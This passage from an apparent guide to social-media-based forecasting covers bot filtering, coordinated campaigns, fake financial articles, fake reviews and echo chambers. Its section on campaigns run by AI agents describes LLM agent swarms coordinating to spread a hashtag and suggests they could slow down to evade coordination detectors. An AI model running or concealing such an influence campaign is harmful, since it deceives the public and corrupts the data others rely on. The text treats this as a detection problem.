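| 10% bots, 90% caught, 5% false alarms | 9,000 | 4,500 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 2% bots, same detector | 1,800 | 4,900 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 10% bots, error rates from Varol and colleagues | 8,900 | 13,500 | 60% | 1.4% |
| 15% bots, simulation by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser | 3,000 | 2,100 | 41% | 12.6% |

The cautious cut-off in the last row removes fairly few people, about 2,100, but it leaves most of the bots, so their share falls only from 15 to 12.6 per cent.

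Losing people at random would add only a little noise, but the 4,500 people in the first row are not a representative sample. Varol and colleagues found that their detector tended to misjudge unusually active users, people who tweet in several languages, organisations, and people whose other apps post to Twitter for them.

Suppose that 9,000 of the 90,000 people are heavy posters who share everything, so that 1.2 per cent of them report a job loss in a given week, compared with 0.3 per cent of the rest. The true index is 0.39 per cent. If all 4,500 wrongly removed people are heavy posters, the index among the remaining people falls to 0.35 per cent, about a tenth too low. Fitting the equation corrects for this error, as it does for a steady share of bots, as long as the error stays the same.

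The share of real people that a bot detector removes by mistake may well change, because losing a job can turn someone into a heavy poster. A person out of work might post every day about applications, share dozens of vacancies and repeat the same appeal for contacts, all of which looks automated. If layoffs push more people into this pattern, the detector removes more of the newly unemployed just as unemployment rises, and an unemployment index built from the remaining posts understates the rise.

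Removing heavy posters from an index of investors' mood can also remove useful information. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (Akimitsu and Hounyo, 2026) models tweets about a company as the work of three kinds of contributor. Specialists post repeatedly and know something about the company, automated accounts post repeatedly and add no information, and other people post once, mixing some information with the day's fad. A rule against repeat posting would remove the specialists along with the bots. But repeat posters are not necessarily well informed. When Akimitsu and Hounyo fitted their model to tweets from 2018 to 2024, foreign companies listed in the United States had a larger share of repeat authors than American ones but a less precise signal. They suggest that the investors who know these companies best are largely absent from English-language Twitter.

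### What removal did in practice

Removal can take away a large part of the data. Eminente and colleagues started with 750,698 tweets about vaccines from 321,180 users, and after dropping the marked accounts they had 421,186 tweets from 222,690 users. This removed about 30 per cent of the users but 44 per cent of the tweets, because the marked accounts averaged more than three tweets each and the others fewer than two. They were modelling how interest in the AstraZeneca vaccine spread among Italian users, so the study offers no evidence on whether the smaller dataset would forecast better.

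In their foreign-exchange study, Mozetič and colleagues tested the data against an outside quantity. They classed an account as a trading robot if more than three quarters of its tweets matched one of eight standard patterns, and as a spammer if it had posted over a thousand tweets and others had retweeted fewer than 1 per cent of them. To count as a trading company or an individual trader, an account had to be active for more than 30 days and be retweeted more often. A classifier trained on 44,000 hand-labelled tweets then marked each tweet as "buy", "hold" or "sell".

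The researchers took about 750 announcements by central banks and governments, averaged each group's opinion over the following hour, and tracked the exchange rate for a day. When trading companies leaned towards buying euros, the euro gained around 0.1 per cent more than its earlier trend implied, and when they leaned towards selling, it fell. Individual traders' opinions gave a similar but weaker result. The opinions of robots and spammers had no useful relation to the exchange rate, so there is good reason to leave them out. The size of the gain may be overstated, because the rules seem to use each account's record over the whole three years, including retweets it had not yet received at the time of an early announcement, and someone trading in 2014 could not have sorted the accounts so well.

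The study also found that users had later deleted 4.7 per cent of the tweets, a problem that a bot filter would miss. One trading company had deleted 11 recommendations, all of them wrong, so anyone who collects its old posts today will see a better record than its followers saw. Leaving out the deleted tweets did not raise the study's measured returns, but forecasters should still save posts as they appear.

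Bouadjenek, Sanner and Wu judged users by results. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Social Media for Stock Market Prediction* (2022), they studied posts about a thousand stocks from 2015 to 2019, mainly on StockTwits, a network for investors where users can label their own posts "bullish" or "bearish". They removed the users whose labels most consistently mispredicted the share price, which tended to improve predictions made from the remaining users' labels. Among hundreds of thousands of users, many will be wrong repeatedly by chance. The researchers partly guarded against this by choosing whom to remove using one part of the data and measuring the improvement on another. Based on what the removed users posted, they conjectured that these users might be bots. This hardly matters for a forecast, because a person who is reliably wrong does as much damage as a program. The method requires quick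 and frequent results to check users against, which share prices provide but monthly sales do not.

Some bots distort the apparent links between companies as well as the sentiment about them. *Cashtag piggybacking* (Cresci, Lillo and colleagues, 2018) examined nine million tweets from May to September 2017 that contained cashtags, which are stock symbols after a dollar sign, such as $AAPL for Apple. Some tweets named a famous company beside a tiny one in an unrelated industry. The tiny companies mostly traded outside the main exchanges, and 76 per cent of the tweets about companies in that market were retweets, against 23 per cent overall. A detector classified 71 per cent of the accounts behind the suspicious tweets as bots, and Twitter suspended 37 per cent of the accounts a few months later. In an index of attention, such tweets would create a surge of interest in the tiny company and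 add some meaningless mentions of the famous one. A forecaster can limit the damage without judging which accounts are bots, by ignoring tweets that name many unrelated companies.

Removing every bot could also discard posts that affect share prices. Yang, Varol and colleagues cite research by Fan, Talavera and Tran (2020), along with Cresci's, as evidence that some bots post in bulk to manipulate share prices. If such a campaign succeeds even for a day, its posts help to predict that day's price, although they contain no information about the company. Someone forecasting tomorrow's price might count bot posts separately and use the count as an extra input, but this would make no sense for forecasting next quarter's sales.

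### Seeing bots that are not there

People tend to overestimate how common bots are. Yan and colleagues asked Americans what share of social media accounts were bots, and the average answer was 31.9 per cent, at least double what researchers estimated at the time. After the participants tried to tell bots from people in a set of profiles, the average rose to 37.8 per cent. The experiment had no control group, so part of the rise may come from asking the same question twice.

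After Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, viral posts claimed that Russian-run accounts had fallen silent in political communities in Germany, the United States and Britain. In October 2026, the Ukrainian site Texty used Yan and colleagues' study to explain the story's appeal in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"). The article quoted the researcher Renée DiResta, who said the story also appealed to people because it is comforting to believe that one's political opponents are not real.

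Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* checked the claim against Graphika's own data. On Sunday 11 October, accounts in communities around the German party AfD published 40,365 posts, 4 per cent fewer than a week earlier. In the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 per cent. The chart behind many of the viral posts showed automated web traffic from Yandex's network, mostly from the program that indexes pages for its search engine. Graphika sells this kind of analysis and had an interest in showing its value, but it published the counts. A forecaster can run the same comparison on their own data before blaming bots for a sudden move in an index.

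One person's suspicion that an account is automated is weak evidence, but independent suspicions from many people are worth something. Elmas analysed more than a million checks that members of the public made on Botometer between 2020 and 2023. The accounts they checked were typically almost four years old, twice the age of a typical tweeting account, and had more followers and tweets. Only 4.4 per cent were less than a month old, so people were mostly checking established, busy accounts, which detectors are also prone to misjudge. However, accounts that many different people checked had higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them. The suspensions are the better evidence, because the scores come from the same tool that people were using.

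Analysts who overestimate how common bots are will trust a detector's flags too much and remove real accounts. With the detector from the first row of the table, a flagged account has a 67 per cent chance of being a bot if 10 per cent of accounts are bots. An analyst who believes the proportion is 31.9 per cent will put that chance at 89 per cent and see little need to check. Checking by hand can also introduce bias. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more inclined to call an account a bot when they disagree with it, so an analyst who owns a stock may remove real users who are pessimistic about it.

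### Delete, down-weight or run the forecast both ways

Deletion is the simplest policy, but a small change in an account's score, say from 0.74 to 0.78, can take it from counting fully to not counting at all. Down-weighting avoids this by counting each account in proportion to the chance that it belongs to a person. In the first row of the table, a third of the flagged accounts are people, so each flagged account would get a weight of one third. If only 2 per cent of accounts were bots, the right weight for a flagged account would be about 0.73. The forecaster has to estimate these chances from a hand-checked sample, since a detector's score is not a probability.

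Down-weighting is not always better. The table below uses the same 100,000 accounts. The 10,000 bots normally never mention work, and 0.4 per cent of people report a job loss. In the first case, the bots start a campaign in which 1 per cent of them claim to have lost a job. In the second, there is no campaign, but real layoffs hit the 4,500 people the detector wrongly flags, and 2 per cent of them report a job loss.

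| Policy | Change in index: bots start a campaign | Change in index: real layoffs among flagged people |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | none | up 20% |
| Keep everyone | up 28% | up 20% |
| Delete flagged accounts | up 3% | none |
| Count each flagged account as a third | up 11% | up 7% |

Deleting suspected accounts almost eliminates the false rise but misses the real one completely. Keeping every account does the reverse, and down-weighting suspected accounts gets both partly wrong. The choice depends on which mistake is more likely and which would do more harm. A hedge fund forecasting from sentiment about a small company's shares has good reason to delete, because many people would gain from faking that sentiment. A state agency counting job losses should worry more about deleting the accounts of people who are unemployed.

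Once a detector is in place, comparing forecasts with and without it takes little extra work. The forecaster builds one index from all accounts and another from the cleaned set, fits the equation separately to each, and compares the two forecasts in an out-of-sample test. If they are equally good, the one without a detector is simpler and has fewer parts that can break. If the cleaned index forecasts better, the forecaster should score old and new accounts with the same detector version and cut-off. Trying twenty cut-offs and keeping the one with the best result would favor a cut-off that did well by chance.

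Calculating both indexes is useful even after choosing one. In the table, the full index and the cleaned index move apart by 20 per cent or more in both cases, so a widening gap is a sign that something has changed among the flagged accounts. Someone has to read the posts to find out whether the cause is a campaign or a wave of layoffs. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend checking a random sample by hand, with separate samples for each language or subject. With 200 flagged accounts, the estimated share of real people will usually be within about seven percentage points of the truth, not counting mistakes by the checkers. That is precise enough to distinguish a group that is one-third people from one that is three-quarters people. Checkers are less likely to let their expectations affect the result if they can't see whether each account's posts push the forecast up or down.

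## Spotting coordinated campaigns and false reports

A bot detector scores accounts one at a time, so it misses a campaign in which every account looks ordinary. The thirty shareholders who agree to praise their company on the same morning would all pass. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) gives another example. One Twitter user changing their account name is unremarkable, but accounts that take turns using the same names are probably coordinating. The researchers looked for groups of accounts that acted together, whether people or software ran them. They had bot scores for three of their five case studies, and in two of those three, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans.

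### Linking accounts that act alike

Their method starts with a guess about what the accounts in a campaign would have in common. They call this shared feature a trace. It can be what the accounts post (such as a link or an image), when they post, or a detail of their profiles. As with the clustering detectors described earlier, the program then scores each pair of accounts by similarity. It discards the weaker connections, and someone reads the posts in each cluster of accounts that remain connected.

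The case study closest to business forecasting was a search for "pump and dump" schemes, in which promoters talk up an asset they own and sell it once others have bought. Pacheco and colleagues collected tweets about 25 cryptocurrencies from 887,239 accounts between January 2017 and January 2019, then looked for accounts that tweeted in the same half-hours. A shorter window would have missed many matches, and a whole day would have produced many false ones. The researchers ignored accounts with fewer than eight tweets, because almost any two users will post once or twice in the same half-hour. They gave less weight to matches in busy half-hours and kept the strongest 0.5 per cent of the connections between accounts.

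Some of the clusters were promoting particular coins and hinting at inside knowledge of the business. Others were spam accounts or coordinated adverts. In one week of December 2017, the prices of three small coins jumped after bursts of synchronised tweets, but the tweets were commenting on prices that were already moving. Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to attribute a price change to any single cause.

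*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes tools that use other traces. They connect accounts that retweet the same post (in one case within ten seconds of its publication), post identical or similar text, or reply to the same post. Shared links are probably the best place to start for a sales forecast, since a paid promotion usually has to send readers to a particular page. Unrelated people may share the same link once, but they are unlikely to do so repeatedly within moments of each other.

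### How fans and news readers get caught

Accounts can behave alike for innocent reasons. Suppose a headphone maker emails its fans a newsletter at nine on a Monday, with five links and a share button for each. One fan shares links 1 to 4 and another shares links 2 to 5. They have three links in common out of the five that either of them shared, so their similarity is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Now suppose a marketing agency gives the same five links to ten hired accounts, and two of those also overlap on three out of five. This pair gets the same score as the fans and posts at the same times. The wording also matches, because the share button writes the text. Pacheco and colleagues name share buttons on news sites as a source of this kind of false match, along with popular memes and activists who use a hashtag together to draw attention to their cause.

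Judging whether two accounts match too closely for coincidence requires an estimate of how closely they would match by chance. A week has 336 half-hours. Two accounts that each post in eight of them, chosen at random, will coincide 0.19 times on average (8 × 8 ÷ 336), so six shared half-hours would be very suspicious. But if both people post only between eight and midnight, there are just 56 half-hours available, and the average rises to 1.1. If both follow a company and post whenever it makes an announcement, several coincidences a week are normal. The number of pairs also matters, because ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs, and a one-in-a-million coincidence will turn up about fifty times among them.

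A fixed cut-off does not solve this, because some connections will always be in the strongest 0.5 per cent, even in a week with no campaign. Pacheco and colleagues suggest, as future work, randomly shuffling which accounts left which traces and comparing the real connections with the shuffled ones. That would give a proper estimate of how strong connections can be by chance, provided that the shuffling allowed for many accounts being active at once in the evenings and around announcements. They also recommend reading the posts in every cluster. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that some coordinated patterns have nothing to do with manipulation.

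A forecaster would have to look beyond the Monday newsletter to tell the fans from the hired accounts. Fans opened their accounts in different years, post about other things, and stop acting together when no newsletter has gone out. Even then, how to count the accounts depends on what is being forecast. For an index of opinion, it is reasonable to count a cluster that repeats one message as a single voice. For a sales forecast, two thousand fans who share a link to new headphones may well be two thousand buyers, and counting them as one would discard the most useful information in the data.

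### Campaigns run by AI agents

Copied text and simultaneous posting are easy to spot, and they occur because a person or a simple script is managing many accounts at once. Groups of AI agents, which are language models that post and react without step-by-step instructions, can avoid both. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that these groups can test many versions of a message and spread whichever works best. They can also stay in a community for a long time, so a campaign can start without a burst of new accounts. *IO Factory* (2026) describes accounts that join a conversation at different times while pushing the same story.

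Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLM agents would coordinate without human guidance in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. They built a small simulation of Twitter with 50 agents. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the candidate. In one version, the ten agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the most organised version they met every five rounds to review results and propose tactics. Each version ran three times for 50 rounds. The more the agents knew about each other, the more they reshared the same posts, the more alike their texts became, and the sooner the hashtag spread. Just knowing who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as the meetings did.

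This result is partly reassuring for forecasters. The more closely the agents worked together, the stronger the traces that coordination detection looks for, and making each account more convincing does not hide ten accounts repeatedly resharing each other. But the agents' task was to spread a hashtag, and they were not rewarded for staying hidden. Agents that also had that goal might accept a slower campaign to leave weaker traces. There were also only fifty agents, and resharing by ten accounts would be much harder to notice on a real platform with far more users.

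The simulations can measure a campaign's influence, which is almost never possible with real data. *IO Factory* defines this influence as how much further the simulated public moves towards the campaign's aim than in a matched run without the campaign. A company under attack has no matched run, so the closest substitute is a similar company that the campaign did not target, and the two will always differ in other ways.

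### The Cracker Barrel logo

On 19 August 2025 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel introduced a new logo, and within hours angry posts and calls for a boycott spread on X. PeakMetrics, which sells monitoring of online conversations, analysed a sample of 52,000 posts on the subject from the first 24 hours. It flagged 44.5 per cent of them as probably automated, and 49 per cent of those that mentioned a boycott. It also flagged about 24 per cent of the more than two million posts made from 19 August to 5 September. According to PeakMetrics, human-run meme and activist accounts started the dispute and bots then amplified it.

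These are a seller's estimates, with no published error rate. Even if they are accurate, deleting every flagged post would reduce the first day's sample from 52,000 to about 28,900, and the whole period's total by only a quarter. An index of mentions would still have shown an enormous jump.

PeakMetrics also reports that 70 per cent of the boycott posts used identical wording. If the 49 per cent flagged as automated come from the same set of posts, then at least 21 per cent of boycott posts used that wording without being flagged. Some of these may come from bots that the detector missed, and others from people who copied a slogan they liked. The company calls the bots "AI-driven", although one would expect identical wording from older kinds of bot. Some accounts posted the same message 10 to 20 times each, which would distort an index much less if it counted accounts instead of posts.

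Whether the anger came from customers is a separate question, and a more important one for a sales forecast. Cracker Barrel soon brought back the old logo, but *Cracker Barrel's inconvenient fact* (Durbin, 2025), an Associated Press article, reported that the people who loved it had already stopped going to the restaurants. Three weeks later, *Cracker Barrel sees lower sales, weaker customer traffic ahead in coming year* (Durbin, 2025) reported that the company expected both declines despite restoring the logo. A forecaster who trusted the posts would also have predicted a fall in sales. But sales had been declining before anyone saw the new logo, so the posts would have contributed little to getting the direction right.

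### False reports and share prices

A single false report can move a market if enough people believe it for a few minutes. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. US share prices dropped sharply, then recovered within minutes once the agency denied the report. In November 2022 someone bought one of Twitter's new verification ticks, posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly, and announced that insulin was free. Lilly's shares fell by about 4 per cent the next day, and many people blamed the post. Other drug makers' shares fell that day too, so it is unclear how much the post contributed.

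To study false reports systematically, researchers need examples they know to be false. An undercover investigation by Rick Pearson, who wrote for Seeking Alpha, a website where independent authors publish articles about shares, provided some. A public relations firm offered him money to promote certain companies without disclosing the payment. He played along to find out how common this was, then gave his evidence to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which prosecuted. *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) compares 171 of these paid promotions, by 20 authors about 47 listed companies, with 334 articles by the same authors that were not paid promotions. "Fake" here means that someone paid the author to deceive readers, whether or not the prediction later came true.

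In the three days after publication, trading volume rose over 50 per cent more after a fake article than after an ordinary one, and the share price fluctuated about 40 per cent more. The fake articles mostly praised tiny companies. For companies as small as the smallest tenth on the New York Stock Exchange, the share price rose by an average of 8 per cent over six months, lost all of that gain within a year, and ended about 2.5 per cent below where it had started. One of the paid articles promoted a drug-delivery technology that Biozone had already stopped developing. The number of Biozone shares traded rose from about 1,100 on 25 September 2013 to more than 4.5 million two days later.

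The SEC was more likely to pursue schemes that had worked, so these effects are probably larger than those of a typical fake article. Many of the companies were issuing press releases at the same time, which Kogan and colleagues tried to account for. Other evidence is mixed. Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* (2018) describes a study in which prices reacted no differently to fake articles than to matched genuine ones. *The Impact of Fraudulent False Information on Equity Values* reports that false information moved prices and volume for at least two weeks, even after the SEC or another credible source had denied it. Overall, false articles seem to attract attention reliably but to move prices mainly in stocks that few professional investors follow.

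Filtering such articles out is difficult. Kogan and colleagues used software that looks for signs of lying in a person's choice of words, such as avoiding "I" and "me". With a cautious cut-off, it flagged 18 of the 505 articles as fake and was right about 17, but it missed 154 other fakes. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, which used a later SEC case, found no evidence that readers who commented on the articles could identify the fakes, though machine learning did better. The cautious filter would do little to improve a forecast, though it would remove almost no genuine articles.

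Fake articles also weakened investors' response to genuine ones. After the SEC made its investigation public in 2014, trading in response to all articles on the site fell by 5.2 per cent, while trading in response to the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* did not change noticeably. The published version of the paper, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), puts the fall for small companies at 23.5 per cent. An equation fitted before the announcement would have overestimated how strongly investors later reacted to the site's articles, true or false.

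Timing can help a forecaster spot false reports. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reported on a study of 125,475 articles, which found that fake ones tend to appear in the days before a company's quarterly results, when uncertainty is highest. They lose their influence once the real figures come out. Posts from the days before results therefore deserve more suspicion than posts from the week after.

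### A bad measure can be a good predictor

A forecaster can use a post to measure what someone thinks or has experienced, but only if the writer is a real person reporting sincerely. Even a fake or insincere post can be used as a predictor if the target tends to move after posts like it appear. A paid article about Biozone was worthless as a measure of the company's prospects, but it would have been useful for forecasting the next day's trading volume.

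A false post can help predict an outcome only if people see it, act on it, and affect that outcome before the forecast period ends. Fake posts that nobody reads only contaminate the index.

Sales usually respond weakly to coordinated campaigns. Suppose that a retailer's sales have fallen by 0.5 per cent for every extra 1,000 customers who complained online the month before. A boycott campaign then adds 20,000 accounts, and 400 real customers join in. A forecast that treats all 20,400 as customers predicts a fall of 10.2 per cent, while one that excludes the campaign accounts predicts 0.2 per cent. If a tenth of all customers hear about the boycott and a tenth of those stay away, sales actually fall by 1 per cent. The first forecast is then about ten times too high, and the second captures only a fifth of the fall. The forecaster also needs to know how many customers heard about the campaign,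 which has to come from a survey or from visits to shops because the posts do not contain it.

Share prices can respond within minutes, because a trader only needs to believe that other traders will react. How to use the posts then depends on the forecast horizon. Kogan and colleagues found that, on average, a share worth 100 before a fake article rose to 108 after six months and fell to 97.5 by the end of the year, so someone who bought at 108 lost almost 10 per cent. A surge of paid praise should therefore raise the forecast for the next few months and lower it after that. But forecasters rarely know which praise is paid, and Kogan and colleagues point out that investors at the time could not have built their method, because nobody had yet identified the fake articles. Suspicious clusters, like bot posts, are best kept as a separate input, so that forecasters can check in past data whether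 the price usually rose or fell after them. If they are mixed into a general mood index, they push every forecast in the same direction.

### Fake reviews and the law

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) studied private Facebook groups where sellers recruited people to write positive Amazon reviews. Buying reviews briefly raised a product's average rating, which increased sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, particularly for new products, which suggests that many of the products were poor. The inflated rating was therefore a fair predictor of that month's sales but a bad measure of quality, and a manufacturer using it to plan a year's stock would have ordered too much.

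Fake reviews now carry civil penalties in the United States under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), usually called the Consumer Reviews Rule. The rule also bans payment for reviews that must be positive or negative, undisclosed reviews by insiders, and the suppression of bad reviews. It also bans selling or buying fake signs of social media influence. BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators* lists followers, likes, views, shares and comments among them. This ban applies only if the buyer or seller knew or should have known that the signs were fake, and only if the signs are used to misrepresent influence "for a commercial purpose" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence*, 2024). It would probably not cover an activist network that makes a boycott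 look larger for political reasons.

Enforcement began slowly. By late December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation in one case and sent warning letters to ten companies (DLA Piper, 2025). Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller. Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale* reports allegations that employees had written reviews and that the company had created fake profiles, run by software, to comment on its own Facebook and Instagram pages. TruHeight and its two principals must pay $750,000 (MyChesCo, *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment*). In May 2026 the Justice Department and Illinois filed a complaint against Premium Home Service, according to Inside Privacy's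 *Consumer Reviews Rule*.

In November 2026, the clothing retailer Shein agreed to a much larger settlement of $100 million, in a wider dispute that also covered shipping times and the origin of cotton (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The order forbids Shein to suppress negative reviews, though the company admitted no liability. A retailer that stops hiding bad reviews will see its average rating fall even though its products are no worse. A forecaster's notes should therefore include the date of any such order, along with the dates on which a platform deletes bots. The TruHeight case is also a reason to leave comments on a brand's own pages out of an index.

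### When the index suddenly jumps

Forecasters feel pressure to react quickly to a spike, because the value of a real one lies in acting early. A routine written beforehand makes it easier to decide calmly. It should begin by defining a spike based on the index's own history. For instance, Graphika's Sunday counts of German political posts varied so much in ordinary weeks that a tight threshold would have raised false alarms.

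When the alarm goes off, the forecaster leaves the new index value out of the equation and issues the baseline forecast with a note that the index is under review. The review needs a deadline, perhaps one working day for a weekly forecast and a few minutes for a share price. Without one, the index would be missing in the weeks when an early warning is most useful.

The forecaster next traces where the spike came from, first ruling out a change in their own search phrases, software or data supplier. They then look at the earliest posts and the first accounts with many followers, which often show whether the surge followed a real event, a joke or a false report. They also count how many different accounts are involved, how many share the same text or link, and how many had ever mentioned the subject before. Graphika's *Before You Respond* (2026), written for companies facing online criticism,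 also considers whether the conversation has reached the people whose behaviour matters. Thousands of angry posts may stay within one community that never bought from the company.

The next step is to check the posts against an independent source. News coverage often isn't independent, because journalists write about the posts. Till receipts, visits to the company's website, cancelled orders, or a statement from the organisation that a rumour concerns are better checks. Official figures are usually the best check, but they can also be wrong. In May 2020, for example, Connecticut miscounted its unemployment claims.

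Finally, the forecaster records the size of the spike, what the trace and the second source showed, whether the value went back into the equation, what the forecast would have been under the other choice, and, once it arrives, the real figure. After a dozen spikes, the record will show whether holding values back was worth the delay, and whether some kinds of spike predict the target even when the posts behind them are fake. It may also show that the forecaster investigated unwelcome spikes but accepted without checking those that agreed with the forecast. Applying the same threshold to rises and falls, before anyone looks at which way the forecast would move, makes that mistake less likely.

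## Allowing for confirmation bias in what people post

After a forecaster has filtered out bots and campaigns, the remaining posts come mostly from real people who mean what they write, but they can still mislead a forecast. Someone who decides that a company's shares will rise tends to follow others who think so, sees more posts that agree, and posts again in the same direction. The platform's ranking system then shows more people the posts that draw the most reactions. The forecaster counts every post as separate evidence, but many of them may go back to the same few posts.

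### Following people who agree

The best evidence on the early steps comes from labelled posts on StockTwits, a social network for investors. Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins (2023), in *Echo Chambers*, studied about 400,000 users and found that self-described bulls were about five times as likely as self-described bears to follow someone who was bullish about the same stock. Investors showed this preference even though they lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to seek out opposing views.

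An earlier draft by Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins (2021) describes the method in full. They took 33 million labelled posts from 2013 to mid-2020 and dropped accounts that had ever posted more than 1,000 messages in a day. A user counted as declaring themselves a bull on a stock if at least 90 per cent of their posts about it that day were bullish. They then tracked whom each user followed over the next 50 days. Bulls followed an average of 0.37 more bulls per declaration, while bears followed 0.08 more bulls. Bears likewise preferred to follow other bears.

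Over those 50 days a bull saw 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than a bear did. Counting each author once a day, 95 per cent of what bulls saw was bullish, against 65 per cent for bears. Even the bears' feeds were mostly bullish, because about 80 per cent of all labelled posts were. The preference for like-minded users remained when the researchers compared bulls and bears on the same stock on the same day, so news about the company does not explain it. Pump-and-dump schemes probably don't explain it either, since the effect was slightly larger when the researchers left out smaller companies.

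Bulls who mostly followed other bulls in the first ten days repeated their view on nearly twice as many of the next 20 days as other bulls. Cookson and colleagues could not tell whether the feed strengthened these bulls' belief or whether people with strong convictions both follow and post more. Either way, an index that counts posts gives these users extra weight.

Users' opinions were also a poor guide to prices. Over five trading days, shares returned 1.88 percentage points less, relative to the market, after a bullish declaration than after a bearish one. The gap was 2.33 points for users whose feeds had been entirely one-sided for a month, and about 1.4 points for users with evenly split feeds. A trader could not simply have earned these differences by betting against the crowd, because the comparison sets each declaration against others about the same stock in the same month, and nobody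 knows a month's average return until the month is over.

### What ranking adds

Ranked feeds seem to concentrate attention on a few accounts more than they sort people by opinion. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, compared the chronological and ranked Twitter feeds of the same 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning users in February 2023. Attention was more concentrated in the ranked feeds, which scored 0.46 against 0.24 for the chronological feeds on a scale where higher values mean that fewer accounts dominate. Elon Musk's account reached 94 of the 376 users in the chronological feeds and 179 in the ranked ones. Sorting by party was weaker in the ranked feeds, at 0.06 against 0.15, which suggests that it came mostly from users' own choices.

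*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) also concludes that a chronological feed spreads engagement more evenly over the accounts people follow. Unlike Efstratiou and colleagues, it finds that such a feed makes the debate less segregated. The findings may differ because one study measured which accounts appeared in people's feeds and the other modelled whose posts people engaged with.

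Ranking can also change whom people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to a chronological or a ranked feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed shifted towards conservative positions on current political issues by 0.12 standard deviations, and more of them followed conservative activists. Moving from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the accounts they had already found. If investors or shoppers behave similarly, a platform that tries a new ranking system and then drops it may permanently shift an index built from its posts.

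Popular posts are a biased sample of all posts. In an experiment in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), news read by people with more extreme views became more popular when the ranking gave more weight to engagement and personalisation. According to the review of earlier audits in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), X's ranked timeline favours emotionally charged posts and amplifies divisive ones that users say they do not want.

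A forecaster who collects only "top" posts, or weights posts by likes, builds these preferences into the index. Posts in Gauthier and colleagues' ranked feeds averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feeds. On StockTwits, bulls liked about 41 bullish posts in the 50 days after a declaration, and bears liked about three. Weighting by likes therefore counts the same bulls twice, once when they post and again when they like each other's posts.

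### How many independent opinions there are

Suppose an index averages n posts, each with variance σ², and any two of them have an average correlation of r. If the posts were independent, the variance of the average would be σ²/n. Correlation adds a term for every pair of posts, which raises the variance to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of k independent posts has a variance of σ²/k, and setting the two equal gives

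independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 10,000 posts and r = 0.01, the denominator is 100.99, so even this small correlation reduces the posts to the equivalent of about 99 separate opinions. Similarly, 10,000 people who split into 100 groups of 100, with perfect agreement within each group and no correlation between groups, have an average correlation of almost exactly 0.01 and hold only 100 separate opinions.

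The table shows the typical random error in the share of bullish posts when the true share is 80 per cent.

| Average correlation r | Opinions in 10,000 posts | Opinions in 1,000,000 posts | Typical error with 10,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.4 points |
| 0.001 | 909 | 999 | 1.3 points |
| 0.01 | 99 | 100 | 4 points |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 13 points |

If r is the correlation between posts, the number of independent opinions they represent cannot exceed 1/r. At r = 0.01, collecting a hundred times as many posts can add only about one independent opinion. A forecaster who assumed the posts were independent would see a four-point rise as ten times the normal error and look for a cause, even though a change of that size is ordinary.

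Past data give a rough estimate of r, the average correlation between posts. Suppose that on days without company news, the bullish share of 10,000 posts has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 if the posts were independent. The variance is then 25 times what it would be for independent posts, so 1 + (n − 1)r = 25 and r is about 0.0024. The 10,000 posts are therefore only as informative as 400 independent ones. This method overstates r somewhat, because real changes in mood also move the bullish share.

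The correlation probably changes over time, too. Cookson and colleagues found that selective following was nearly twice as strong around companies' earnings announcements. If posts also become more alike at those times, an equation fitted mostly to quiet weeks will give the index too much weight when traders are watching it most closely. The formula covers only errors that vary from day to day, not a self-selected sample or a permanent excess of optimists.

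### Evidence that influence does little harm

Like-minded people can hold independent opinions. If a thousand customers each try a pair of headphones, dislike them, and only then find one another online, the forecaster has a thousand separate reports. The opinions become dependent when one person's post changes what another thinks or posts.

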